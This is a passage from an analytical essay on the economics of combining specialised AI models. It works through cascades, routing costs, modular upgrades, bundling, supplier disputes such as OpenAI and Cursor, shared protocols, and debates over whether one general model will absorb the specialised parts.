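The argument holds even with a lot of this duplication. Suppose, as a crude simplification, that each model with 50 billion weights uses 80% of them for basics that all the others also learn. The remaining 10 billion weights per model still add up to 1 trillion, twice as many as the single large model has. The advantage disappears only if the basics take up about 91% of each model. Developers can also avoid most of the duplication by fine-tuning all the specialists from one foundation model, which spreads the cost of the basics across them.

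A more serious objection is that the number of weights does not measure what a system can do. If a proof is too hard for every one of the hundred models, a large combined total of weights will not help them find it. A task may also need chemistry, law and statistics at once, and the specialised models then have to pass each other information that one large model could combine internally. Drexler's arithmetic shows how much a budget could store across many models, which matters most when tasks divide neatly by subject.

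Reusing existing models also matters when small models are already good enough. Drexler estimates that the strongest models for vision and for speech recognition have about 2 billion weights or fewer, while the strongest language models have hundreds of billions or more. A developer gains little by using one enormous model for all these tasks if its only advantage is in language.

### Trying the cheap model first

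The router described earlier picks a model before any model has answered. In a cascade, by contrast, the system tries a cheap model first, and a checking program either accepts its answer or passes the question on to an expensive model. If the cheap model costs *c* per question, the expensive one costs *C*, and the system passes on a share *e* of the questions, the average cost is

*c* + *eC*

With *c* = 1, *C* = 10 and *e* = 0.3, the average cost is 1 + 3 = 4, which is 60% less than using the expensive model every time. At these prices, the cascade costs more than using the expensive model alone if it passes on more than 90% of the questions, because the developer pays for two answers to each question passed on.

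As a share of the expensive model's cost, the saving is 1 − *c*/*C* − *e*, where *c* and *C* are the costs per question of the cheap and expensive models and *e* is the share of questions passed on to the expensive one. If the cheap model costs a tenth as much as the expensive one and 30% of questions are passed on, the saving is 60%. Further price cuts would make little difference, since even a free cheap model would raise the saving only to 70%. Keeping the price the same but passing on only 10% of questions would raise it to 80%.

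*FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) gives the example of a small business that answers 360,000 customer questions a month. Answering them with GPT-4 would have cost about $21,200 at the list price in March 2023. The model behind ChatGPT cost about a sixteenth as much for questions and answers of the same length, so a cascade that tried it first on every question and passed 30% on to GPT-4 would have cost about $7,700. List prices have changed, but the percentage saved depends only on the ratio between the two prices and the share of questions passed on.

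Chen and colleagues also built a cascade and measured the savings. They chose from 12 language models from five companies and used up to three in sequence. The checker was a small language model, trained on questions with known answers to estimate whether an answer was right. One cascade had to decide from a news headline whether the price of gold was going up or down. The cheapest of its three models, GPT-J, answered first, and the system accepted the answer if the checker scored it above 0.96. Otherwise it tried a second model, with a threshold of 0.37, and used GPT-4 if that answer also fell short. This cost 80% less than using GPT-4 alone and was 1.5% more accurate.

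To match the accuracy of the best single model, the cascades needed the following amounts:

| Task | Best single model | Its cost | Cascade's cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold price from headlines | GPT-4 | $33.10 | $0.60 | 98.3% |
| Whether a legal sentence overrules an earlier case | GPT-4 | $9.70 | $2.60 | 73.3% |
| Questions about a passage | GPT-3 | $72.50 | $29.60 | 59.2% |

The cascade saved 98.3% largely because the headlines task barely needed GPT-4. At less than 2% of GPT-4's cost, the cascade can have sent GPT-4 only about one question in fifty. The small gains in accuracy were possible because the models made different mistakes, with GPT-4 wrong and GPT-J right on about 6% of the headlines.

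The formula leaves out mistakes by the checker. Suppose the cheap model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and the expensive model can answer all of those plus 20 of the remaining 30. A perfect checker sends only the 30 questions the cheap model got wrong to the expensive model, and the system gets 90 right. A weaker checker might send 20 that the cheap model got wrong and 10 that it got right. The cost would be the same, but the system would get only about 83 right. Checking a choice between a few fixed labels is much easier than checking an essay or a computer program, so the savings in *FrugalGPT* may not carry over to those tasks.

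OpenAI tried routing on a much larger scale. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT ran on several models, and a router switched to deeper reasoning for questions that seemed to need it (Fortune, 2025). On 11 December, OpenAI ended this automatic switching for users of its Free plan and its low-cost Go plan. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that their default became the fast GPT-5.2 Instant.

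*OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), a short news summary, reports that the router raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% in four months. It also reports that the router reduced ChatGPT's daily users because people preferred speed to better answers. These figures are second-hand, but they are consistent with how routing affects cost. A router that picks one model per question costs (1 − *e*)*c* + *eC* on average, where *e* is the share of questions sent to a reasoning model, *c* is the cost of a fast answer and *C* is the cost of a reasoning answer. If *C* is ten times *c*, raising *e* from 1% to 7% increases the average cost by about half, from 1.09*c* to 1.63*c*.

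Whether a router saves money depends on which model people would use without it. Chen and colleagues compared their cascades with sending every query to the best model. ChatGPT's free users had mostly been getting the cheap model, so the router added to OpenAI's costs for them and was meant to improve their answers.

ChatGPT still has automatic switching, but it plays a smaller role. With GPT-5.4, OpenAI moved it to a settings menu, as The Decoder's *OpenAI overhauls ChatGPT's model selection* reports. In October 2026, OpenAI assigned a model called GPT-6 Sol to paying users and another, Luna, to free ones, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes a slider that lets paying users choose how much the model thinks. Business customers can still have ChatGPT add thinking automatically, but individual subscribers don't have this setting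 on the web. When users reach a limit on thinking, ChatGPT may continue with another model. OpenAI therefore still divides work between cheaper and more expensive models, but mostly by subscription, user choice and usage limits.

### Replacing one part at a time

A system made of separate parts also gives its developer more chances to improve it. Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark worked out the value of these chances in *Design Rules* (2000), a study of how computer makers came to build machines from interchangeable parts. They treat each redesign as an option, because the developer can try it and keep the old version if the new one is worse.

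Suppose a developer redesigns a whole system at once, and the change in quality follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of *σ*. Half of the redesigns are worse than the old system, so the developer discards them and gains nothing. The average gain across all redesigns is *σ*/√(2π), or about 0.4*σ*.

Now suppose the system has *j* equal parts that contribute to quality independently. Variances of independent changes add up, so each part has a variance of *σ*<sup>2</sup>/*j* and a standard deviation of *σ*/√*j*. The developer tries one new version of each part and keeps only those that are better. Each part then gains 0.4*σ*/√*j* on average, and all of them together gain

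*j* × 0.4*σ*/√*j* = 0.4*σ*√*j*

Splitting the design into *j* parts multiplies the value of one round of experiments by √*j*. If *σ* is 10 points on some test, redesigning the whole system gains 4 points on average, while redesigning four separate parts gains 8. The gain is larger because the developer can keep a good new part even when the other new parts are bad.

The derivation assumes that a new part is worth the same whatever the other parts are. BLIP-2 allows a small test of this, because Li and colleagues combined two vision encoders with two language models and trained a connector for each pair. These are the scores on questions about pictures:

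| | OPT, 2.7 billion weights | FlanT5-XL |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller vision encoder | 49.7 | 62.3 |
| Larger vision encoder | 52.3 | 63.0 |

The larger encoder added 2.6 points with OPT but only 0.7 with FlanT5-XL. On a second test, it added 0.7 points with OPT and lost 0.2 with FlanT5-XL, although differences that small could be due to chance. The gap between language models was wider in Lee and colleagues' experiments, where the same vision encoder helped Nemotron much more than GLM-5.2 on questions with several pictures.

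When parts depend on each other like this, a developer who tests each one separately may not find the best combination. With four parts and two versions of each, the developer would have to try all 16 combinations instead of making four separate comparisons. Separate testing would still have worked for BLIP-2 on the first test, since both upgrades helped in either order. It only requires that the better version of each part stay better when the other parts change.

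*LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* compared vision encoders by putting each into an otherwise identical system built on the language model Qwen2.5-7B. Among the four encoders tested at the lowest resolution, average scores for reading text and documents ranged from 52.3 for CLIP to 56.2 for the developers' own encoder. The developers then used their encoder with Qwen3, a different language model, assuming its advantage would carry over.

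Replacing a part also has costs, because a new encoder needs a new connector and someone has to test the result. These costs can grow faster than √*j*. In the earlier example with *σ* = 10, suppose that the cost of checking how each pair of parts works together is equivalent to half a point. Two parts form one pair, three form three, four form six and five form ten. The net gain is then 5.2 points for two parts, 5.4 for three, 5.0 for four and 3.9 for five. With these invented numbers, a developer would do best to stop at three parts.

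### Delay and skilled work

Combined systems are often slower, because one part may have to wait for another. In a cascade, the hardest questions take longest, since the expensive model starts only after the cheap one has failed. In *Uni-LaViRA*, one call to the language model took 30 to 60 seconds, or 80 to 150 when the online service was busy, while the local software that planned and carried out the robot's movements took less than a hundredth of a second. A one-minute wait between instructions may be acceptable in an experiment, but a robot that slow would be of little use in a busy warehouse.

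The largest cost missing from the GPU figures is probably skilled labour. Two engineers who each cost their employer $200,000 a year would cost $100,000 for three months spent joining models, about six times the computing budget of *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5*. Failed attempts add further computing costs. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* reports about a month of GPU time for the whole study, including preliminary and failed experiments, or roughly ten times what training LLaVA-1.5 took.

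Drexler accepts that the need for skilled work has held specialisation back. Somebody has to decide where a specialised model would help, choose its training data and judge its answers, and the people who know enough about medicine or materials to do this rarely know how to train models. He concludes that training ever larger general models has so far been the easiest course because money was easier to obtain than time, knowledge and coordination.

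He expects AI assistants to remove this obstacle by guiding experts through the work and coordinating the finished models. That could happen, but his evidence for how quickly companies are adopting such systems is weak. It comes from a footnote that an AI model wrote. He says he did not check the footnote and asks readers not to cite it as fact.

The labour matters less as use grows. Chen and colleagues note that a cascade needs labelled examples similar to the questions it will receive. Suppose labelling 2,000 examples costs $2,000. With the cascade described above, the business with 360,000 questions a month would save about $13,500 a month and recover the cost in five days. A business with 3,600 questions a month would save $135 a month and need 15 months, by which time the models and their prices would probably have changed.

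## Which market pressures favour combined products?

Even if a combined product is cheap to make, a company deciding whether to sell it also has to consider what buyers will pay for several abilities at once, what rivals charge, and whether suppliers will keep providing the parts.

### Selling vision and text together

Suppose an insurer mainly needs a model that inspects photographs of damage, while a law firm mainly needs one that drafts text. The table shows the most each would pay per month, in thousands of dollars.

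| Buyer | Vision model | Text model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Law firm | 3 | 8 | 11 |

A company that sells the two models separately does best by charging 8 for each. The insurer buys one, the law firm buys the other, and the company earns 16. If it cut the price of one model to 3, both buyers would take that model, but it would bring in only 6 instead of 8. If the company sells the two models as a bundle for 11, both buyers take it and the company earns 22. The buyers value each model differently but would pay the same total for the pair, so one price can capture everything they are willing to pay. The economist George Stigler used this argument in 1963 to explain why distributors sold films in blocks.

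The gain disappears if one buyer values both models more than the other buyer does. If the insurer would pay 8 for each model and the law firm 3 for each, the company earns at most 16 with or without a bundle.

Running costs also limit bundling, because the seller pays for computing whenever someone uses a model. If it costs *c* to serve one model to one buyer, separate sale earns 16 − 2*c* and the bundle earns 22 − 4*c*, so the bundle is better only while *c* is below 3. Above that, the vision model costs more to run for the law firm than the firm thinks it is worth. Anthropic's pricing of Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026, fits this reasoning. According to Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back*, subscribers to several plans could at first spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it, but from 8 July they had to pay for it with separate credits. Anthropic may instead have been short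 of computing capacity, though.

A cheap rival can also make bundling less profitable than selling the models separately. Suppose another company starts selling an equally good text model for 2. Neither buyer will now pay 11 for the bundle, because the law firm can get most of what it wants for 2, and even the insurer is better off buying only the rival's text model. The company can earn at most 10 from the bundle, by selling it to the insurer alone for 10 or to both buyers for 5 each. If it sells the vision model separately for 8 and matches the rival's price for text, it earns up to 12.

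The two models in this example never work together. A subscription to a chatbot and an unrelated image generator would earn the same 22, so bundling explains why companies sell several models for one price, but not why they join them. Joining models is profitable when the combination is worth more to customers than the separate models put together. The blind user with the biscuits would pay little for a language model that can't access the label or for a list of ingredients that doesn't answer their question, but might pay well for the spoken warning.

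### Spreading one model over many products

*Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2024) divides the cost of a foundation model into three parts: a very large one-time cost to train it, a much smaller cost to adapt it to each area of use, and a low cost each time somebody uses it. The paper cites an estimate of $630 million for Google's Gemini, about three quarters of it for computing.

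This produces economies of scale, because each additional customer adds little to the total cost. It also produces economies of scope, which means that one company can serve several kinds of customer more cheaply than several separate companies could. If training costs *F* and each adaptation costs *a*, the cost per area for a model used in *n* areas is

*F*/*n* + *a*

With *F* at $630 million and *a* at, say, $5 million, using a model in 20 areas instead of one cuts the cost per area from $635 million to $36.5 million. A company that serves only one of those areas can still compete if it can train a good enough narrow model for less than $36.5 million.

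Owners of foundation models have a reason to put them into as many products as they can. Vipra and Korinek report that Google and Microsoft added their models to email and office software, and that customers created more than 100,000 custom versions of ChatGPT within months of the feature's launch in November 2023. Some of these versions connected ChatGPT to outside services, such as travel planning and the mathematics program Mathematica, so they combined different systems as well as reusing one model.

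Vertical integration is when a company takes over another stage of production, such as the chips its models run on or the applications built with them. Vipra and Korinek list the removal of a markup among its advantages. Suppose 120 people would pay between nothing and $12 for an application, spread evenly over that range, and that running it costs nothing. If one company owns both the model and the application, its best price is $6, at which 60 people buy and it earns $360. If separate companies own them and neither has a rival, the model's owner does best by charging the application's maker $6 per user, and the maker then does best by charging users $9. Only 30 people buy, and the two companies together earn $270. Integration leaves both the companies and the users better off in this example.

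The risk is that an integrated company stops supplying its competitors or supplies them on worse terms. Vipra and Korinek cite OpenAI's early access programme for GPT-4, which gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley an advantage over their rivals. They suggest rules to stop a model's owner from favouring its own products if the model becomes a platform on which other companies sell.

Vipra and Korinek expected the market to divide in two, with a few companies holding some market power at the frontier and strong competition among makers of less capable models. OpenAI's models accounted for 69% of spending on generative AI in 2023, counting both ChatGPT and Microsoft's products. Yet OpenAI and Google were competing so hard in early 2024 that their prices barely covered running costs. Vipra and Korinek thought this competition might end as training became too expensive for most companies, and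 considered a trillion-dollar model by 2030 conceivable. This is a bold extrapolation. At the average growth rate they use, just over threefold a year, a training cost of $630 million would reach about $550 billion after six years.

### Building on other companies' models

Companies that cannot afford to train a frontier model can still build products from other companies' models. For example, Cursor, an AI-assisted code editor, offered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. SpaceX bought Cursor's maker, Anysphere, for $60 billion in August 2026.

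Cursor's success as an application built on rented models only partly explains the price. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout*, the two companies had agreed in April to combine Cursor's product with SpaceX's computing resources, and SpaceX had an option to buy the company or pay a $10 billion fee. SpaceX already owned xAI, which makes the Grok models, so the purchase was also vertical integration by a model maker.

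SpaceX's purchase of Cursor put Cursor's supply of OpenAI models at risk. On 28 August, two weeks after the purchase closed, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end its contract with Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel for a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI also refused to supply future models in the meantime, including Astra, its most advanced. It argued that it could not trust SpaceX to keep to its terms, because Twitter had broken a contract after Elon Musk bought it and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* explains that the admission concerned distillation, which means training one model on the output of another.

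Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that he had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. He added that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of user traffic. Engadget reports the figure as 5% of customers, which could be very different, since many customers may use an OpenAI model only occasionally. Truell also had an interest in making the loss sound small. But if he was even roughly right, OpenAI, whose models had taken 69% of spending in 2023, was a minor supplier to one of the best-known AI applications three years later. This is evidence against the idea that one early leader would keep the market, though not against concentration among a few companies.

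OpenAI extended access on 12 November instead of cutting it off, and Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that the company set no new deadline. On 2 December OpenAI announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had by then renamed the product Grok Build. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that the product now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, and that the agreement has stronger protections for how customers use the models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms.

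*OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI credited the reversal to technical progress by the two teams but did not explain what that progress was. Clubic repeats two guesses from the news site TechCrunch. OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public, and SpaceX may have wanted to keep popular models in a product it had just paid $60 billion for. Neither guess has been confirmed, but both would mean that a supplier also loses something by leaving a successful combined product.

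OpenAI never withdrew, so the case does not show how well Cursor would have coped. If it had, programmers could still have paid OpenAI directly and used their own access keys in the editor, or reached its models through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud services.

### When a model disappears

Users of Claude Fable 5 had much less warning. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released the model, the US government banned foreign nationals from using it and a related model, Mythos 5. The ban applied even inside the United States and would have included Anthropic's foreign employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic reported in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. The government lifted the controls on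 30 June, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

A customer who bought Fable 5 through two cloud companies would still have lost access when the US restricted it. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst cited in InfoCom's *Οι ΗΠΑ άρουν τους περιορισμούς στα μοντέλα Fable 5 και Mythos 5* (2026), makes this point about regulators' decisions in general. The customer could have switched to one of Anthropic's other models, which stayed available, and accepted weaker results. A second model from another company would also have helped if Anthropic itself had become unavailable.

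Using several suppliers gives protection only if they can replace each other. Suppose a product needs a vision model, a language model and a speech generator from three companies, and each is available 99% of the time. If failures are independent, the product works 0.99<sup>3</sup> of the time, or about 97%, compared with 99% if one such supplier provided all three. If the developer has a backup supplier for each part, a part fails only when both its suppliers do, or 0.01% of the time, and the product works about 99.97% of the time. Backups help less if one event can stop both suppliers of a part, such as an order that covers every model above a certain capability. The developer also has to write prompts for each backup and test it in advance.

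Planned retirements affect many more models than sudden bans do. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), a guide for programmers that draws on OpenAI's documentation, explains that OpenAI gave six months' notice before removing these models from its service for developers. Customers' fine-tuned versions would stop working on the same day, so a company that used one as a component would have to adapt another model.

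Replacing a retired model can also change the price. Suppose a company uses GPT-5 mini to sort documents, with a billion tokens of input and 100 million of output a month. At the prices TecAdmin lists, it pays $450 a month. GPT-6.1 Terra, the replacement OpenAI recommends, would cost $1,500 for the same number of tokens. The simpler GPT-6 Luna would cost $150, so the company's new bill depends on whether Luna is accurate enough for the job.

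A developer that downloads a model's weights and runs the model on its own computers can keep using it after the provider retires it. However, the developer has to pay for the hardware and maintenance, and the strongest models often can't be downloaded.

### Common protocols

Changing suppliers or adding parts is easier when the parts communicate through a shared standard. Without a standard, connecting 20 applications to 50 tools could require 20 × 50 = 1,000 separate connectors. With a standard, each application and each tool needs only one, for a total of 70.

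Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for this purpose in November 2024. A developer offers a tool, such as a search of a company's customer records, by writing a small program called a server, which lists the tool's functions and the inputs each one needs. An application gives this list to its model and passes the model's requests to the server. Google launched the Agent2Agent protocol in April 2025 for exchanges between agents, which are systems that can carry out tasks over several steps. Each agent publishes a description of its skills, and other agents can send it tasks and collect the results without access to its model, prompts or tools.

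OpenAI announced support for MCP in March 2025, although Anthropic, a direct competitor, had designed it. Google announced support the following month. By December 2025, when Anthropic transferred the protocol to a foundation, MCP had more than 10,000 active public servers, and its main software kits had 97 million downloads a month. Google launched Agent2Agent with more than 50 partner companies and transferred it to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, when more than 100 companies supported it.

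Rivals of the company that designed MCP have adopted it, which is good evidence that they found a common standard useful. The counts of downloads and supporting companies are weaker evidence, because automated systems can download the same kit many times a day and a company can declare support for a protocol without using it in any product. Neither count measures how many working products combine parts that would otherwise have stayed separate.

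Both protocols standardise how parts exchange messages, but not what the messages contain, so a misread label would still pass from one part to the next. The protocols also leave suppliers free to choose their customers. OpenAI's dispute with SpaceX was about trust and contract terms, so a better technical connection would not have settled it.

### Reasons to keep products separate

Many buyers have one narrow task and no use for a broader product. A company that sorts invoices may value text processing at 8 and image generation at nothing, so it would refuse the bundle priced at 11. If a buyer's questions are all easy, the cheap models that make cascades and routers economical can also compete with the combined system.

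Suppliers may also enter their customers' markets. A start-up selling an email assistant built on GPT-4 would soon have faced a similar feature in the office software of Microsoft, which was also OpenAI's largest investor. The purchase of Cursor left OpenAI and Anthropic selling models through a competitor's product. The Free Press Journal expects Cursor to rely more on Grok, while Cursor's owner promises to keep supporting various outside models. So far, Anthropic has promised more computing for Claude in Cursor, and OpenAI has returned after first trying to leave.

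A supplier that lets its model be used in someone else's product takes on the added risk that a competitor will train on the model's answers. Limits on such training protect the supplier, but they can also prevent a developer from using one component's output to improve another.

Liability is a further reason for caution. Vipra and Korinek observe that legislation often does not specify who is responsible when an AI system causes harm, especially in sectors where such systems are new. They also note that some workplaces penalise staff for disregarding an AI system's analysis, which leaves staff with an unfair share of the risk.

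The allergy warning shows how much this could matter. Suppose the assistant gives a million answers about allergens a year, one in 10,000 is dangerously wrong, and one in 100 of those leads to a successful claim for $200,000. The developer would face about one claim a year, at an average cost of 20 cents per answer. These numbers are invented, but 20 cents is many times the cost of a short answer from a small language model at the prices above, so even rare errors could cost more than ready-made parts save.

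The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product. An injured person can claim against the manufacturer of the finished product and, in many cases, the manufacturer of a defective component. The assistant's developer could therefore be liable for a misread label even though another company trained the vision model. It might recover the money from that company, but it would first have to establish which part failed, possibly without access to the model's weights or training data.

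## Will one general model absorb the specialised parts?

The allergy assistant's developer could answer for it more easily if one model did everything, because there would be one supplier and one place to look for the mistake. Large models have already taken over some jobs that once needed several parts. In VisionAssist, for example, Gemini both interprets the picture and writes the answer. Absorption means that one model learns to do what previously took several parts. If it goes far enough, combining specialised models may prove to be a temporary phase.

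### General intelligence as a collection of services

Drexler made the best-known forecast in the other direction, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He described a large collection of services, each of which does a bounded task such as translating a document or designing an aircraft part. Some services would coordinate others, and some would develop new services whenever people wanted something that no existing one could do. The whole collection would then have general intelligence, even if no single service did. Earlier writers on very capable AI had mostly imagined a single agent pursuing its own goals. Drexler thought a collection of services would be a safer way to build powerful AI.

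A service in this sense does one task but may draw on broad knowledge. In Drexler's example, knowledge of geophysics helps a system translate a geophysics paper, so he expected good translators to learn from very broad collections of text and apply all of that knowledge to translating.

He also separated developing a service from running it. A company can collect data from a fleet of self-driving cars, covering millions of miles a day, and train the next version on it in one place, so the cars do not need the machinery for training. A finished product with one purpose is also easier to test before release.

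### Paying for general ability once

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a 2023 online reply, argues that this forecast left out foundation models. (CAIS stands for "comprehensive AI services".) The reply takes Drexler to mean that developers would train a new model from scratch for every task, though it concedes that he may not have intended this. Training from scratch was affordable in 2018, when budgets were tiny, but it becomes very wasteful once a good model takes 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train.

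The reply illustrates the waste with invented numbers. Suppose automating any one task separately costs $1 trillion, but a developer could instead spend $999 billion on a general model and then adapt it to each task for $1 billion. Automating *n* tasks would cost 1,000*n* billion dollars separately and (999 + *n*) billion dollars with the general model.

| Tasks automated | Separate models | One general model, adapted | How many times dearer separate models are |
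|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | 1 |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion | 9.9 |
| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.099 trillion | 91 |

The two approaches would also automate work at different paces. With separate models, companies would automate the most profitable tasks first and reach the others gradually as the economy grew. With a general model, they could automate almost nothing until they had spent $999 billion, and almost everything soon afterwards. The reply softens this conclusion because generality comes in degrees, and GPT-4 was more general than GPT-3. It estimates that going from automating a few valuable tasks to automating nearly all human work would take five to ten orders of magnitude more training compute. Developers can sell many intermediate models along the way.

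The example's result depends on its assumption that 99.9% of the cost of each task is common to all of them. Suppose instead that the general model costs $500 billion and each adaptation another $500 billion. Ten tasks then cost $5.5 trillion, a saving of 45%, and the saving stays below 50% however many tasks are added. The reply's assumption is probably close to right for adapting a language model to summarise contracts, but it is less accurate for adapting one to control a robot arm, which takes recorded demonstrations and a large new module.

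The reply gives its own reason to expect specialised models, which is that general ones cost more to run. After fine-tuning a model for a task, a developer will want to compress it as far as the task allows. An AI chief executive might need all the generality available, but a translator could run on much less computing. If a general model costs one cent per translated page, a compressed one costs a tenth of a cent, and producing the compressed model costs $9,000, the developer recovers the money after a million pages. The specialised model in this case starts as a copy of the general one, so a general model can absorb specialised skills in training and still be turned into specialised models for use.

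Commenters on the reply disagreed about whether events had refuted Drexler. One argued that the field could have become modular but plainly had not, since three large laboratories dominated it with three large foundation models, and every copy of GPT-4 was identical. The reply's author answered that GPT-4, however general, was still a bounded service. Work might also be divided among general models, as an economy divides it among people who could each do many jobs. Another commenter remembered Drexler saying he could easily imagine the whole collection of services on one floor of DeepMind's building, in which case the dominance of a few companies is not evidence against his view.

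Treating training and use separately resolves much of this dispute. Developers share the expensive part of training across services, so the forecast was wrong if it required a new model for each one. But customers turn the same few foundation models into many products with fine-tuning, prompts and tools, and that part of the market looks much like Drexler's description.

### The argument for one enormous model

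*Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right*, an online essay, goes further than the 2023 reply. It claims that training many different AIs makes little economic sense, and that a developer should put as much computing power and data as possible into one model. According to the essay, every few months someone announces a specialised system that beats the leading models at medical diagnosis or legal reasoning, and the next general model overtakes it a few months later. The essay grants only minor exceptions, such as Go.

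Its deeper argument is that people specialise because they can't copy a colleague's skills, life is too short to master every profession, and explaining things loses information. Companies, contracts and markets are ways of coping with these limits. An AI that had learned contract law could pass the relevant weights to another AI as easily as copying a file, so the two would have no need to trade.

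Developers generally can't copy a skill from one present model into a different one, because a weight only does its job together with the other weights in its network. When Lee and colleagues tried to carry Kimi's connector over to other language models, the conversion gave them only a rough starting point, even though the connector was a small module with a simple job. Copying works well between identical networks, but in that case the second network already has the skill. A developer who wants the skill in a different network usually has to train that network for it.

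The essay also oversimplifies the market, which has larger exceptions than Go. AlphaFold 3 is a separate model that predicts the structures of molecules, and VisionAssist still uses separate components for speech.

One commenter on the essay objected that even a very powerful model needs to be given the context of a particular job, which amounts to specialising it. The author replied that this context is usually small, since people become competent in most jobs within six months to three years, and much of what they learn is common to the profession. A single model could also hold the context of two jobs and switch between them.

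Another commenter doubted that this would remain easy once models keep learning after release. If each copy changes its own weights as it works, their weights diverge and the copies may no longer be able to exchange what they learn. If they instead keep their experience as text in their context, the context eventually fills up. A skill recorded there may also depend on that copy's other notes, so another copy would use it less well.

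The two sides nearly agreed that the answer depends on whether important new context will grow faster than a single model's capacity to learn it. A commenter guessed that it always will, while the author expected the contexts that matter for actual jobs to be manageable.

A general model is also limited by the data it can access, not just by its capacity. Hospitals won't hand over patient records to train a shared model, and companies won't hand over their plans, though both are useful context. Even a model with unlimited memory would have to consult such material separately, with permission, for one customer at a time. Another commenter compared adopting someone else's weights to copying code from a software library, where the code takes a lot of work to integrate and may not be trustworthy.

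### A mathematical argument for specialists

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, try to prove that a system of specialised agents will beat a single model. They first note that a single model has to use one set of weights for every task. Suppose a model has a single weight *θ* and its error is *θ*<sup>2</sup> on one task and (*θ* − 2)<sup>2</sup> on another. A specialist with *θ* = 0 makes no error on the first task, and a specialist with *θ* = 2 makes none on the second. If one model has to do both tasks equally often, its average error is lowest at *θ* = 1, where its error is 1 on each.

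With one weight, the general formula for this penalty is

∑<sub>*k*</sub> ½ *α*<sub>*k*</sub>*h*<sub>*k*</sub>(*θ* − *θ*<sub>*k*</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

where *α*<sub>*k*</sub> is task *k*'s share of the work, *θ*<sub>*k*</sub> is the best setting for that task, and *h*<sub>*k*</sub> measures how sharply the error rises away from it. In the example, each task has a share of ½ and an *h* of 2, so the penalty is ½ + ½ = 1.

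The penalty arises whenever no setting is best for every task. A large network can often avoid it, unlike the single weight, because the request is part of the network's input. The same weights can produce French in response to one prompt and a computer program in response to another. With billions of weights, some setting may well do both about as well as two specialists would.

The second argument is about data. Let *D* be the number of independent quantities needed to describe any possible input, and *d* the number that matter within the hardest single task. With *N* training examples, Liao and colleagues estimate that the single model's error falls in proportion to *N*<sup>−1/*D*</sup>, and the error of *K* specialists in proportion to *KN*<sup>−1/*d*</sup>. If *D* is 20 and *d* is 5, halving the error takes 2<sup>20</sup> (about a million) times as much data for the single model, but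 only 2<sup>5</sup> (32) times as much for the specialists.

The comparison favours the specialists, though a gap this large would be decisive if it were fair. The derivation assumes a router that almost never sends a request to the wrong specialist. It also gives each specialist only the few quantities that matter for its task, while the single model has to learn as if all 20 mattered for every task. A real network can discover during training which ones matter where. The calculation also ignores what the single model can learn from one task that helps with another, such as grammar. The result is therefore best read as an upper limit on what dividing the work could achieve.

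### When to add pictures

Experiments with pictures and text allow a more direct comparison, though only with fairly small models. Late fusion usually means adding pictures to a language model after it has learned from text. Early fusion, or native multimodal training, means training one model on both from the start.

*Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) compares two designs, both trained from scratch. Its late-fusion models pass pictures through a vision encoder before the language part, while its early-fusion models feed patches of the picture almost directly into a single network. The main comparison therefore tests whether a separate vision section helps, but not whether reusing a finished model does.

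The researchers, most of them at Apple, trained 457 models with about 0.3 billion to 4 billion active weights. They calculated each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not trained on, and averaged it over captions, documents containing pictures, and plain text. Loss was proportional to *C*<sup>−0.0492</sup> for early fusion and *C*<sup>−0.0494</sup> for late fusion, where *C* is the amount of computing. In both designs, ten times as much computing cut the loss by about 11%.

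Early fusion had a slight lead among the smallest models, trained faster and used less memory. After further training on LLaVA's examples, models with 1.5 billion weights averaged 47.6% with early fusion and 46.8% with late fusion on questions about pictures. A mixture-of-experts version of early fusion reached 48.2%. Its results suggest that some division of labour can develop inside a single model without anyone assigning it. Some of its experts came to handle mostly pictures or mostly text, especially in the first and last layers. A fixed rule that sent pictures to one expert and text to another worked less well.

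A smaller experiment in the same study did test reuse, comparing training from scratch with starting from DCLM-1B, a language model already trained on more than 2 trillion tokens of text. The model trained from scratch caught up on captions after fewer than 100 billion tokens of pictures and text, but it could need up to 1 trillion to catch up on plain text and documents with pictures. Shukor and colleagues conclude that training from scratch may be more efficient. This is true for a developer who would otherwise have to train on the 2 trillion tokens of text as well, but one who can download DCLM-1B for free avoids up to 1 trillion tokens of training by reusing it.

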